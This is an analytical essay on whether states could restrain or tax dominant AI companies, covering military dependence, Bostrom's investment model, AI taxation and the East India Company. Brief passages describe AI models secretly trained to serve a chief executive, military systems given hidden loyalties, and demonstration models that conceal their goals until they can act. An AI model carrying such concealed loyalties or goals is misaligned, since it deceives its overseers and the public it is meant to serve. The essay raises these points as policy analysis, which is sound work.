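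These two expectations are compatible, because politicians may be eager to share control of AI companies but unwilling to restrain them. Forethought's argument depends only on their willingness to take control, since a government that takes over a company has stopped its owners from ruling. Citizens also need politicians who are willing to restrain the companies.

### Armies and police that depend on one company

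Officials may notice the danger and want to act, but find that their police and soldiers rely on the company. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* describes how this could happen. People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers find them. Auditors may need it to catch fraud that is too fast and subtle for people. Eventually every army may need it to defend against other armies that use it.

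Supplying AI to the police and army would not give any single company much power if several sold equally good AI. When Planned Obsolescence published the post, the leading companies were within a few months of one another, and customers could switch between them fairly easily. The danger comes if AI speeds up AI research. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI might then become so much better than everyone else's that nothing else could defend against it. The police and army would have to buy protection from the same company that might threaten them. If its AI secretly took orders from the chief executive, it would in effect be a double agent inside the government.

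The American military depended on private suppliers long before it used Anthropic's Claude. It has bought aircraft from private companies for decades without their directors becoming rulers. But a company that runs a model on its own computers has more control than an aircraft manufacturer, because it can change the model or shut it off overnight, while the air force keeps the jets it has paid for even if the manufacturer objects. A government could prevent this by keeping its own copy of the model on its own machines, though the copy would soon be out of date and might have been secretly trained to serve someone else.

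Governments could also fall back on models that anyone can download. In tests covering progress up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that such models trailed the best ones in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this finding might not hold for the large jumps in capability since then. A lag of several months is tolerable for most government work today, but downloadable models would be useless in a contest in which each month brought years of progress. The dependence argument therefore holds only if progress is fast.

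Planned Obsolescence favors two remedies. Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally, so that none could keep the best AI to itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to put the company first. Both rules would need an outside inspector. The obvious drawback of the first is that criminals could buy a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra and use it to hack if its safeguards failed.

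Dependence also affects whether a government could keep control of a company it had seized. Seizure can leave even an unopposed ruler worse off if staff leave and growth is lost. If the company supplied the army's systems, the government would have to trust those systems during and after the seizure. It would be in a much stronger position if, several years earlier, it had insisted on its own copies, its own inspectors and a second supplier.

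### Bostrom's case for protecting owners from the state

Forethought treats the government's ability to seize an AI company as a safeguard, whereas Bostrom would like to make seizure as difficult as possible. In his *open global investment* model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments worldwide can buy their shares, and the host government sets safety rules. The present situation is already a rough version of this. Bostrom says he proposed the model for comparison with other options, not because he was highly convinced of it.

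The model separates regulation from ownership. The American government could still ban an unsafe product, vet technical staff or even stop the development of more advanced AI models until they met safety standards. It would tax profits as usual but promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Since a future government might break these promises, Bostrom suggests ways to make that costly:

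- The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, as oil and mining companies do in unstable countries.
- It could place many of its data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word.
- Several countries could each hold a digital key, and the American data centers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. With nine countries and a threshold of four, for example, any six could shut the data centers down by staying silent.

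Bostrom wants these barriers partly to prevent a race between countries. A Chinese investor who expects to lose everything once an American company succeeds has little reason to prefer its shares to those of a Chinese rival. If foreign governments and wealthy people trust that they will keep their shares, they have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Powerful American shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose the company's seizure. Risky projects would need approval from both the company and the government, rather than from the government alone, as they would under nationalization.

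Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalization. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared a nationalized project equally and nobody else got anything, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, and adds that taxes on the companies' profits would spread the benefits further.

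The comparison is sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. The same formula implies that if the United States gave foreigners an equal share in 5 percent of the project's benefits, the coefficient would fall to about 0.91, and the advantage Bostrom finds would disappear. His estimate also covers shares in general, and founders and early investors may own much more of an AI company than typical shareholders own of the whole stock market. The division of profits also doesn't show who makes the decisions, because one version of the model has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share.

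The result reverses if only Americans count. Bostrom assumes that a nationalized project would give every American an equal stake, which means a Gini coefficient of 0. He reports that the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, which implies a coefficient of at least 0.53. Foreigners may therefore do better under Bostrom's model while most Americans do worse.

Bostrom doubts that Americans would share control equally. The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for his doubt, since Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. Forethought worries more about rule by one person than about how many countries take part. It reasons that moving control from one person to a hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while extending it to all eight billion multiplies that number by only another 80. By that measure,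 a nationalized project that stayed democratic would be far better than one that a president captured, even though both would exclude most of the world.

One practical objection is that the United States may be unable to make a believable promise. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* records Bostrom's reply that this affects whether the model will happen, not whether it is desirable. He also points out that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. But that trust may not last once the government no longer needs to borrow.

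Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the danger of human extinction. Bostrom replies that governments don't usually confiscate money that people made under the existing rules, and that moral praise and blame may be better tools. He would accept higher taxes, as long as they stayed well below 100 percent. In the online discussion of the paper, he gave the example of an extra 10 percent tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Someone who gained $3 trillion would pay an extra $200 billion, which would barely reduce that person's power.

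More seriously, barriers against a greedy government also hinder a responsible one. A court or a foreign government cannot easily tell whether officials want to take a company for its profits or because its owners are about to become too strong to control. Spreading data centers across several countries weakens the best physical reason to think the state would win. Bostrom would leave the government its regulatory powers, but owners obey regulators mainly because police can enforce the rules. The promises would be safer with an exception for companies that hide their most capable models or refuse inspection, although a greedy government would then try to use that exception.

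### Whom the state serves if it wins

A government that could tax AI companies heavily and command them in an emergency would restrain their owners, but it might also need its citizens less. Oil states are a partial precedent. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxes on its people's work. Such a government has less reason to educate its citizens or bargain with them, because its revenue doesn't depend on their effort or consent.

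*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) applies this argument to AI. If machines replace workers, governments will raise most of their money from AI companies. Suppose a government collects 1,000 a year, 800 of it from wages. A wave of strikes that halves wage income costs it 400. If only 200 comes from wages and the rest from AI companies, the same strikes cost it 100.

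Irwin and colleagues overstate the precedent when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide most of their citizens with a reasonable standard of living, but citizens cannot vote the king or sultan out of office. A rentier state may therefore treat people well while giving them little power to object if that changes. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Countries that are already democracies when AI revenue arrives may be more like Norway. But Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, which a country with advanced AI might not.

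The solution Irwin and colleagues propose, a tax on the use of AI, would itself add to the revenue a government can raise without its citizens' labor. They want legislatures to pass it before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Passing it early would help only if the law also specified who receives the money and was hard for future governments to change.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors made a broader argument about *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. As Irwin and colleagues summarize it, governments and economies respond to people because people make them work. If AI gradually takes over that work, people lose control of the state even if nobody plans it. Each step can look sensible, as when a tax office replaces clerks with a cheaper system or a ministry takes advice from a model that is right more often than its staff. The state's coercive power offers no protection against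 this, because no owner has to defeat the state for it to happen.

Carvalho argues that rich countries built welfare states partly because the upheaval of the industrial revolution threatened them with socialist revolution. Elites had two reasons to share, since they needed workers and feared revolts. AI could remove both by replacing the workers and supplying police that never change sides. Elections and courts might protect citizens for a while, since institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them, but citizens would have lost much of the bargaining power that once supported those institutions.

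A small group could also take over the state suddenly. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few company executives or government officials might gain exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and attack computer networks. These executives or officials might also give military systems secret loyalties. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Testing before deployment might miss such a loyalty, especially if the company's technology were far ahead of the inspectors'. But a chief executive would need the engineers who train the model to cooperate or fail to notice, and any who noticed could warn the government.

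Human soldiers have been a check on rulers as well as on rebels. *Liberty by Design* argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under direct orders, and that a fully automated army would remove this protection. The historical record is less reassuring, since soldiers have often fired on crowds. But a commander who plans a coup can never be sure that they will, and that uncertainty is a deterrent. With automated forces, whoever can give the machines orders holds the state's advantage in force, which could be an elected government, a president who refuses to leave office, or the company that trained the machines.

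Models that put the law above any individual's orders could replace some of the protection that soldiers now provide. The rule would have to cover the government's copies as well as the company's, and someone outside the ruler's control would have to check the training. Forethought's preferred project, run by several democracies, would let the other governments object if one became authoritarian. A single government that had seized an AI company in a hurry would have no partners to object, and its citizens would depend on whatever inspections their courts and legislature could still enforce.

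## Whether taxes can reach AI profits

A government that can still enforce its laws can tax an AI company, which is a milder step than seizing it. But rich countries raise most of their money from wages, and wages may become a small part of the economy if AI does most of the work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood model which taxes could replace those on wages. Tax records and recent laws give some idea of whether governments would collect such taxes from AI owners.

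### The ceiling on taxes from wages

In the model, capital earns a share α of all income and workers earn the rest, 1−α. A higher tax on wages raises more from each hour of work, but people work fewer hours. If workers keep 1 percent less of their pay, they work about ε percent less, where ε is the elasticity. As labor's share falls, output depends less on labor, so the lost hours reduce output less. The tax rate that raises the most money is 1/(1+ε(1−α)), and at that rate the government collects (1−α)/(1+ε(1−α)) of output.

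With an elasticity of 0.5 and a labor share of 50 percent, the best rate is 80 percent, which raises 40 percent of output. If labor's share falls to 10 percent, the best rate rises to about 95 percent but raises only 9.5 percent of output. As α approaches one, the government could take nearly all wages without doing much harm to output, but wages would be so small that revenue would approach zero as a share of output.

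Revenue could still grow in dollars. If output grew tenfold while labor's share fell from 50 to 10 percent, total wages would double. The government would be richer than before but much poorer relative to the owners of capital.

An ordinary 25 percent tax on labor income raises 12.5 percent of national income when labor's share is 50 percent, and 2.5 percent when it is 10 percent. To make up the difference, the government would have to tax the other 90 percent of income at about 11 percent. The United States is already near the 50 percent share. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

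An 11 percent tax is enough only if it reaches all the remaining income, including rent on houses and the profits of small businesses. If a third of that income went untaxed, the rate would have to be 17 percent. If the government taxed only economic rents, and these were a third of the remaining income, the rate would have to be 33 percent. For comparison, the United States already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent.

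### Taxing what people spend

In Korinek and Lockwood's first stage, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Consumption taxes then become the main source of revenue. A consumption tax at a constant rate has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If the tax adds 25 percent to prices, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20 percent of the money when people earned or inherited it.

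A tax on the *normal return* to capital does more damage. The normal return is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, given its risk. A dollar that earns 5 percent a year grows to $4.32 in 30 years, but a 50 percent tax on the return cuts this to $2.10. The tax roughly halves what savers can buy in 30 years and takes nothing from people who spend immediately, so it discourages saving and investment. In the model, a government can always replace such a tax with a higher consumption tax and make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

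If wages disappeared, a very high consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, could make everyone's consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. In practice, people would evade the tax or make more things at home, which limits how high it can go. Korinek and Lockwood accept that some tax on the normal return to capital may be justified once consumption taxes reach that limit. They estimate that the United States could raise all its current tax revenue from a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent.

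A consumption tax has a serious weakness as a counterweight to AI owners. Someone who owns $100 billion in shares in an AI company and spends $50 million a year would pay $12.5 million a year under a 25 percent tax. The owner would keep control of the company and could use the rest of the fortune to buy others. Citizens' gains also depend on the equal payments that the model assumes and, as in the rentier-state argument, a government that no longer depends on taxing their wages has less reason to make those payments.

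### Harvesting AI capital

In the second stage, AI systems produce most of what has value and use a growing share of it themselves, so consumption taxes miss much of the economy. This could happen because a few owners already consume all they want and reinvest the rest, or because AI systems gather resources for their own goals. Korinek and Lockwood compare the AI economy to a growing tree. People live on what the government harvests each year, and the rest keeps growing.

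The best tax rate depends on people's discount factor β, which here applies to well-being instead of money. Korinek and Lockwood assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Lifetime well-being then varies with the tax rate τ as ln τ + (β/(1−β)) ln(1−τ). The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year, and the second is the loss from leaving less to grow. The sum is highest when τ equals 1−β, the rate at which people discount the future. Economists commonly put this at around 4 percent.

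Suppose AI capital starts at 100 and grows 20 percent a year before tax. A 4 percent tax on capital at the end of each year raises 4.8 in the first year, and a 10 percent tax raises 12. But capital grows faster under the lower tax, so the lower tax raises more each year from the sixteenth year on.

The 4 percent tax applies to the capital as well as the profit, so it takes more than 4 percent of the profit. In the example, the government takes 4.8 of a gain of 20, which is 24 percent. Under another common assumption about well-being, people who expect to be much richer later want more now. With 20 percent growth, the best rate is then about 11 percent, which takes nearly two-thirds of the profit.

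The model assumes that the AI economy pays the taxes it owes, even if the police and army depend on that economy. The 4 percent figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much a government should take if it is still in charge, but it is not evidence that the government would still be in charge.

### Separating rents from luck

Korinek and Lockwood would heavily tax rents, the income above the normal return, in both stages. An AI company might earn rents because it has few competitors or controls something others cannot reproduce, such as a unique dataset. But rents are hard to tell apart from the profits of a lucky company.

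Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in AI. Nine lose everything and one gets back $150 billion. The winner's profit is $140 billion, but the ten together make only $50 billion. A 50 percent tax on the winner alone would take $70 billion and leave investors with $80 billion for the $100 billion they put in. If they had expected this, they would not have invested. If the government also refunded half of the losers' losses, it would pay out $45 billion and keep $25 billion, half of the combined profit. Investors would still come out ahead, but few legislatures would want to pay $45 billion to failed AI companies.

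Clausing (2026) argues in *The future of US international corporate tax reform* that the American corporate tax already overlaps heavily with a tax on rents, because it exempts or even subsidizes the normal return on many investments. A 2025 tax law increased the overlap by letting companies deduct more investment immediately. A tax on rents falls mainly on the rich, since the top 1 percent of earners receive 61 percent of capital income above the normal return and the bottom half receive 2.4 percent. The United States therefore already has the main technical requirement for taxing AI rents, a tax office that can apply these rules to large companies.

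### Profits on paper

A multinational company can often choose where its profits appear. When one subsidiary sells something to another, tax law requires them to charge what unrelated companies would charge. Nobody can observe that price for a unique AI model. Suppose an American company licenses its model to an Irish subsidiary for $3 billion a year when a fair price would be $9 billion. It would shift $6 billion of annual profit to Ireland without moving its engineers or computers.

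Clausing reports that American multinationals booked more than 40 percent of their foreign earnings in eight low-tax places in 2023, or about 54 percent counting other places where they paid less than 15 percent in tax. Their profit per employee averaged $37,000 worldwide but was typically $8 million in places with low taxes and little real activity, such as Bermuda.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favors low taxes, argues that the usual data overstate income in tax havens. It puts haven profits at about 8 percent of all American corporate profits. Much of the gap between the estimates arises because Cato's total includes profits made at home. Even Clausing's figures suggest a limited direct loss of tax revenue. Among the 20 largest foreign locations, the low-tax ones held $423 billion of profit, taxed at 8.6 percent on average. Raising that rate to 15 percent would bring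 in roughly $27 billion, a little over 1 percent of the US federal deficit. The indirect loss may be larger, because governments have also cut their tax rates for fear that investment and jobs would leave.

These records cover multinationals in general. Clausing cites an analysis of about 40 companies' 2025 tax disclosures, which found that ten drug and biotech companies saved more tax through havens than the other 30 combined, but several prominent technology firms had not yet reported. Like drug companies, AI companies have assets that are expensive to create and easy to license to a subsidiary.

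### The minimum tax and the American exemption

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a remedy. Part of it, called Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals in each country. If a company books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, that country can collect the missing $100 million itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it under a backstop rule. A haven then gains little by offering a lower rate, since another government will collect the difference.

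By early 2026, 49 countries had adopted the minimum tax. But the Trump administration had rejected the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate, including with higher tariffs, against countries that used it to tax American companies. Republicans in Congress proposed a "revenge tax" on investors from those countries. The other members of the G7 group of rich democracies conceded in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 the wider group agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from both the home-country rule and the backstop, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains.

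The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it applies to a company's average tax rate across countries. A company that pays nothing on $100 in one country and 30 percent on $100 in another has paid 15 percent on average, so it would owe nothing more under a 15 percent minimum tax of this kind. Under Pillar Two, it would owe $15 on the untaxed profit.

The exemption leaves one part of the agreement in force. Countries can still use domestic top-up taxes to raise the tax rate on American subsidiaries to 15 percent, according to another law firm, Weil. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the minimum tax. An AI company that books its profits in Bermuda may therefore have to pay, but the money will go to a territory of fewer than 70,000 people rather than to the countries where its customers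 live or its engineers work. The campaigners Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, still prefer this arrangement to abandoning the agreement.

The episode is evidence that the limits on taxation are not purely technical. Dozens of governments had passed workable rules. They then withdrew the ones that mattered most to American companies because the United States, a stronger state, used its power over trade to threaten them and protect owners from their taxes.

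### Losses now, profits later

The exemption is worth little to a company with no profits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The net loss is a poor measure of the business because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment that reflected the company's rising value. News reports collected by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, put the operating loss at $693 million. Anthropic's own adjusted measure shows an operating profit of $1.6 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

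These figures don't show how much tax Anthropic paid, because taxable income is calculated under separate rules. But they suggest that a tax on its profits would raise little for now. Companies can generally deduct past losses from later profits, and Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It can deduct those costs as it incurs them.

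Meanwhile the owners are already rich. They owe tax on a rise in share prices only when they sell, and American law cancels that tax if they die first. Clausing adds that more than 70 percent of income from American shares goes to pension accounts, endowments, foreigners and others whom the US government does not tax on it individually. The corporate tax is the only way to tax most of this income, but companies pay it years after their shares have risen in value. The tax also does not change who controls a company. Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters however much tax the company pays.

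### Taxing use, computing and electricity

Governments could collect sooner by taxing what AI companies do instead of what they earn. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several such taxes with taxes on unusually high profits. Each tax encourages a different form of avoidance.

| Tax on | What it reaches | How a company might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Profits above a threshold | Owners' unusual gains | Book the profits abroad or attribute them to something other than AI |
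| Use of AI services | Sales to customers, but not training | Customers run a model on their own machines |
| Purchases of computing power | Training and use | Build its own data center |
| Data-center electricity | All computing at the site | Move the computing to another state or country |

The best-developed proposal for taxing use is the token tax. A *token* is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues would add a percentage to the customer's bill and give the revenue to the country where the customer uses the AI, so even a country without data centers could tax it. Since an AI company could underreport its tokens, the company that rents it computers would check the count. If that check failed, the tax office would assume typical usage, and as a last resort inspectors would look inside the system. The proposal is weakest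 when one company owns both the model and the computers, because that company would be checking its own count.

Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt business customers, because taxing the tools of production makes the economy less efficient. Faivre and Cen discuss taxing business use as well, since that is where AI replaces workers and governments lose payroll taxes. The choice depends on whether the government wants only revenue or also wants to slow the replacement of workers. Exempting businesses would leave out many of the largest customers. Even a 10 percent tax on all of Anthropic's sales, at the third-quarter pace, would raise $6.8 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of the federal deficit.

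A tax on use may also fall mainly on customers. If AI companies can raise their prices by the amount of the tax, the owners lose only the sales that the higher prices drive away. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save a tax on computing hardware for the second stage, because before then it would discourage investment that benefits people.

All these taxes raise problems of definition. A company that adapts someone else's model may or may not count as an AI developer, and a company just above a size threshold can split in two to avoid the tax. Taxing electricity avoids most of these problems because utilities already measure it, but the tax would also fall on data centers that do nothing with AI.

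### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia, home to the world's largest concentration of data centers, has enacted such a tax. Operators must pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028 (Wingfield, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, 2026). A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year owes about $9.6 million. The tax also covers some of the power operators generate themselves (Williams Mullen, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers*, 2026), so they cannot always avoid it by building their own power plants.

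Legislators capped the tax at $600 million a year and promised to refund anything above that. Once data centers have used about 55 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, the industry pays no more tax in total, however much more electricity it uses. The state also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment, which was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). At that value, the exemption saves the industry more than three dollars for every dollar of the new tax.

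The industry had long protected its tax breaks by threatening to build elsewhere. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* describes how that threat weakened when other states began to consider restricting or even banning new data centers. Democrats in the state senate bet that they could now ask for more. According to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*, Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed ending the exemption before its planned expiry in 2035, reportedly because she feared investors would stop trusting the state. Virginia restrained the industry only mildly. It could have used the same meters to collect a much larger tax, but legislators and the governor were not willing to go that far.

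### Finding the votes

In the US Congress, a tax has a procedural advantage over most other AI laws. Faivre and Cen point out that budget reconciliation, a special procedure for fiscal bills, lets the Senate pass a tax with a simple majority, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. The president can still veto the tax. Reconciliation also makes tax cuts easier to pass, and Congress used it for the 2025 law that gave companies larger deductions.

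AI companies have more reason to fight over the details of a tax than the many people who would each gain a little from it. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower effective tax rates, although this doesn't prove that lobbying lowered their rates. A narrow definition of AI, a generous credit or a cap like Virginia's may help a company as much as defeating the bill would.

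Clausing's own plan, which uses tools Congress already has, would raise the corporate tax rate to nearly 30 percent for companies with more than $50 million in income (fewer than one in 200 profitable corporations) and tax foreign profits country by country. It would bring in about $4 trillion over ten years, or 0.9 percent of GDP, while the gap in the labor-share example was 10 percent of national income. Capital income would nearly double in that example, so the same rates would raise more, but probably not enough to close the gap. Congress would have to tax capital far more heavily than Clausing proposes, including the large share unrelated to AI.

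For the United States, the limit on taxing AI profits is more political than technical. Hidden profits, disputed definitions and lucky winners would cost the government some revenue, but they wouldn't prevent a determined legislature from collecting a large part of AI profits once they exist. It could collect much less before then, unless it taxed company shares themselves, for example by taking payment in shares.

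Countries that host neither the companies nor their data centers are less able to tax AI profits. They can tax what their residents buy and shut out a company that refuses to pay. But if American officials threaten tariffs, as they did over the minimum tax, those countries will have to decide whether the revenue is worth a trade dispute.

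## Chartered companies, 1600 to 1874

A government can have the legal right and the physical means to restrain a company and still wait generations to do it, as Britain did with the English East India Company, a company-state that both traded and governed territory. According to Srivastava (2022) in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, by 1800 the Company ruled a fifth of the world with a military force larger than England's.

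The Company won control of Bengal, a rich region of India, at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The table shows how long the British state took to respond, measured both from Plassey and from 1765, when the Company gained the right to tax Bengal.

| Year | What the state did | Years after Plassey | Years after the right to tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1767 | Claimed a share of the revenue | 10 | 2 |
| 1773 | Lent the Company money and began formal oversight | 16 | 8 |
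| 1784 | Set up a supervising board | 27 | 19 |
| 1813 | Ended the monopoly of trade with India | 56 | 48 |
| 1833 | Ended the monopoly of trade with China | 76 | 68 |
| 1858 | Took over the government of India | 101 | 93 |
| 1874 | Dissolved the Company | 117 | 109 |

News of the right to tax did not reach London until 1766. Ministers asked for money almost at once but took much longer to ask for control.

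### A monopoly that the Crown could give to someone else

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, describes the arrangement as a partnership in which the Company paid extra customs duties and fought off other Europeans in Asia, while the Crown was supposed to keep English competitors out. Later charters allowed the Company to raise its own troops, govern Bombay and mint coins.

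The Crown was an unreliable partner to the East India Company. The monarch could cancel the Company's monopoly on two years' notice, and James I and Charles I undermined it by licensing well-connected rivals. In 1641 Charles, who was short of money, made the Company lend him its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, and the Company never recovered about half of that sum. In the late 1690s, during an expensive war with France, the Company offered the government a loan of £500,000, but a rival syndicate offered £2 million and received the monopoly. The two companies merged in 1709 and had to lend another £1.2 million, free of interest, to get the monopoly confirmed.

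Kings also tried to become part owners. In 1624 James offered to invest and to send out ships under the royal flag. The Company refused because "there could be no partnership with the King", and it expected the Crown to end up with the whole business. In 1628 it turned down a plan to give Charles a fifth of the stock and profits in return for his protection.

In this period the state could hurt the East India Company without force, by letting others trade. Bogart finds that the Company's monopoly became secure only in the mid-eighteenth century, once party conflict died down and the government could borrow cheaply from the public. After 1744 Parliament changed the terms only when a charter expired. Bogart treats this as a step toward the rule of law, and it was, but it also made the Company's privileges harder to take away just before the Company conquered Bengal.

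### Money before control

The Crown quickly claimed Bengal on paper. In 1757 its lawyers advised that newly conquered places belonged to the king. In January 1758, seven months after Plassey, George II let the Company keep whatever it had taken or might take in India, subject to his sovereignty. These details come from the *Memoir on the Affairs of the East-India Company*, published in 1830 to defend the Company. The Crown then made little use of its claim for almost nine years.

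In 1765 the Mughal emperor, India's nominal ruler, granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Srivastava puts the number of new taxpayers at 10 million, twice the population of England. Robert Clive, who had led the Company's troops at Plassey, spoke of 20 million. The shareholders expected to become rich and raised their annual dividend from 6 to 10 percent. In May 1767 they voted for 12.5 percent, against the wishes of the ministers and the Company's own directors. Parliament capped the dividend at 10 percent and made the Company pay the Treasury £400,000 a year for two years. In 1769 it extended the payments for another five.

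UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* gives this payment as £40,000 every two years and places it in the legislation of 1773. This is almost certainly a mistaken account of the 1767 agreement, since Bogart, Srivastava and the *Memoir* all give £400,000 a year, and Parliament suspended its claim to a share in 1773. The Treasury should have received £2.8 million over seven years. A committee of shareholders calculated in 1781 that it had received £2,169,398, a little over three-quarters of that amount.

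The £400,000 payment was useful to the Treasury, but it was only about 3.6 percent of government revenue, which was £11.2 million a year around 1770 by Bogart's figures. Customs duties on the Company's trade brought in about twice as much as the payment.

The shareholders' committee also claimed that owners had gained only £496,679 in extra dividends from Bengal over fifteen years, less than a quarter of what the state had received. The committee wanted the owners' gains to look small, but much of the money probably did go elsewhere. George Dempster, a director with a seat in Parliament, complained in 1772 that the government, the Company's employees and an unnamed lord, evidently Clive, had used up the money.

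Ministers had good political reasons to take money first. William Pitt the Elder, who led the government in 1767, preferred taxing Indian profits to taxing the American colonies, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019). The colonists could retaliate by refusing to buy British goods, and in 1774 they bought more than 40 percent of Britain's exported manufactures. The people of Bengal, who would ultimately pay, had no comparable way to retaliate.

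Few members of Parliament knew enough about Bengal to govern it. Bowen (2009) reports in *The policy-makers* that only 19 of those elected in 1768 had been to India, and seven of the 19 were Company directors. Most members regarded Indian affairs as the Company's internal business, although plenty of printed information was available.

Agreeing on a payment also let both sides avoid the question of who owned Bengal. Pitt said that the Crown did. The Company's defenders replied that it had paid for its charters and that only a court could settle the matter. The 1767 agreement left the territory with the Company for two years in return for the payment.

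Once the Treasury had a share of Bengal's taxes, it had a reason to want them to stay high. In 1769 the directors wrote to their staff in India of a "union of interests between the nation and the Company". Lord North, the prime minister, told the Commons in 1773 that nobody regretted the loss of the £400,000 more than he did, because the money had helped to reduce the national debt. As in state-firm fusion, the state and the owners were sharing gains at the expense of people who had no say. But Parliament soon showed that it could still restrain the Company.

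### The bailout of 1773

The Company's employees in Bengal could take in money there and issue bills payable by the Company in London. They ignored the directors' limits on these bills, and the amount for which the Company was liable rose from £296,562 in 1770–71 to £1,577,959 the next year (Bowen 2009, *The East India Company crisis of 1772*). The directors could have refused to pay, but a committee warned that this might ruin the Company's credit. Wars in India were expensive, tea was piling up unsold, and a general banking crisis in 1772 made borrowing harder.

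The directors asked the government for £1.5 million. North offered a loan of £1.4 million, which the Company repaid by 1777. Some accounts of the bailout give the loan as £1.5 million, which was the amount requested.

Parliament passed the Regulating Act in 1773. It named a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal, banned officials from taking gifts from Indian rulers, and required the East India Company's directors to send ministers copies of their correspondence on revenue and government. It also required voters in the Company's elections to have held £1,000 of stock for a year. Before 1767, anyone who had held £500 of stock for even an hour could vote.

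The directors protested that the bill would transfer the Company's powers to the Crown and said they would rather go without the loan. North gave way on the largest issue, which was who owned Bengal. The Commons had resolved that territory won by military force belonged to the state, but North left Bengal with the Company and didn't force a decision on ownership. He also let the Company keep its monopoly, the main way of bringing Indian revenue to Britain.

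By 1782 Parliament had been supervising the Company for nine years, but it still could not get the Company's most important employee, Governor-General Warren Hastings, dismissed. The Commons resolved that year that the directors had a duty to recall him, and in October the directors voted to remove him. Nine days later the shareholders told them to reverse the decision, and they did. The ministry refused to approve the letter announcing the reversal to India, but Hastings stayed in office until 1785.

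Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed a stronger remedy in 1783. Seven commissioners named by Parliament would have taken over the Company's territories, revenue and trade for four years. The Company called this confiscation. The bill passed the Commons by 208 votes to 102, but the House of Lords rejected it after George III reportedly let it be known that he would treat anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The government fell soon afterward.

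William Pitt the Younger's government passed a milder law in 1784. It let six commissioners, known as the Board of Control, direct the East India Company's policy in India, while the Company kept its trade and its shareholders. This was soft nationalization, and it passed partly because the Company preferred it to Fox's bill.

### What the directors discussed at 16,740 meetings

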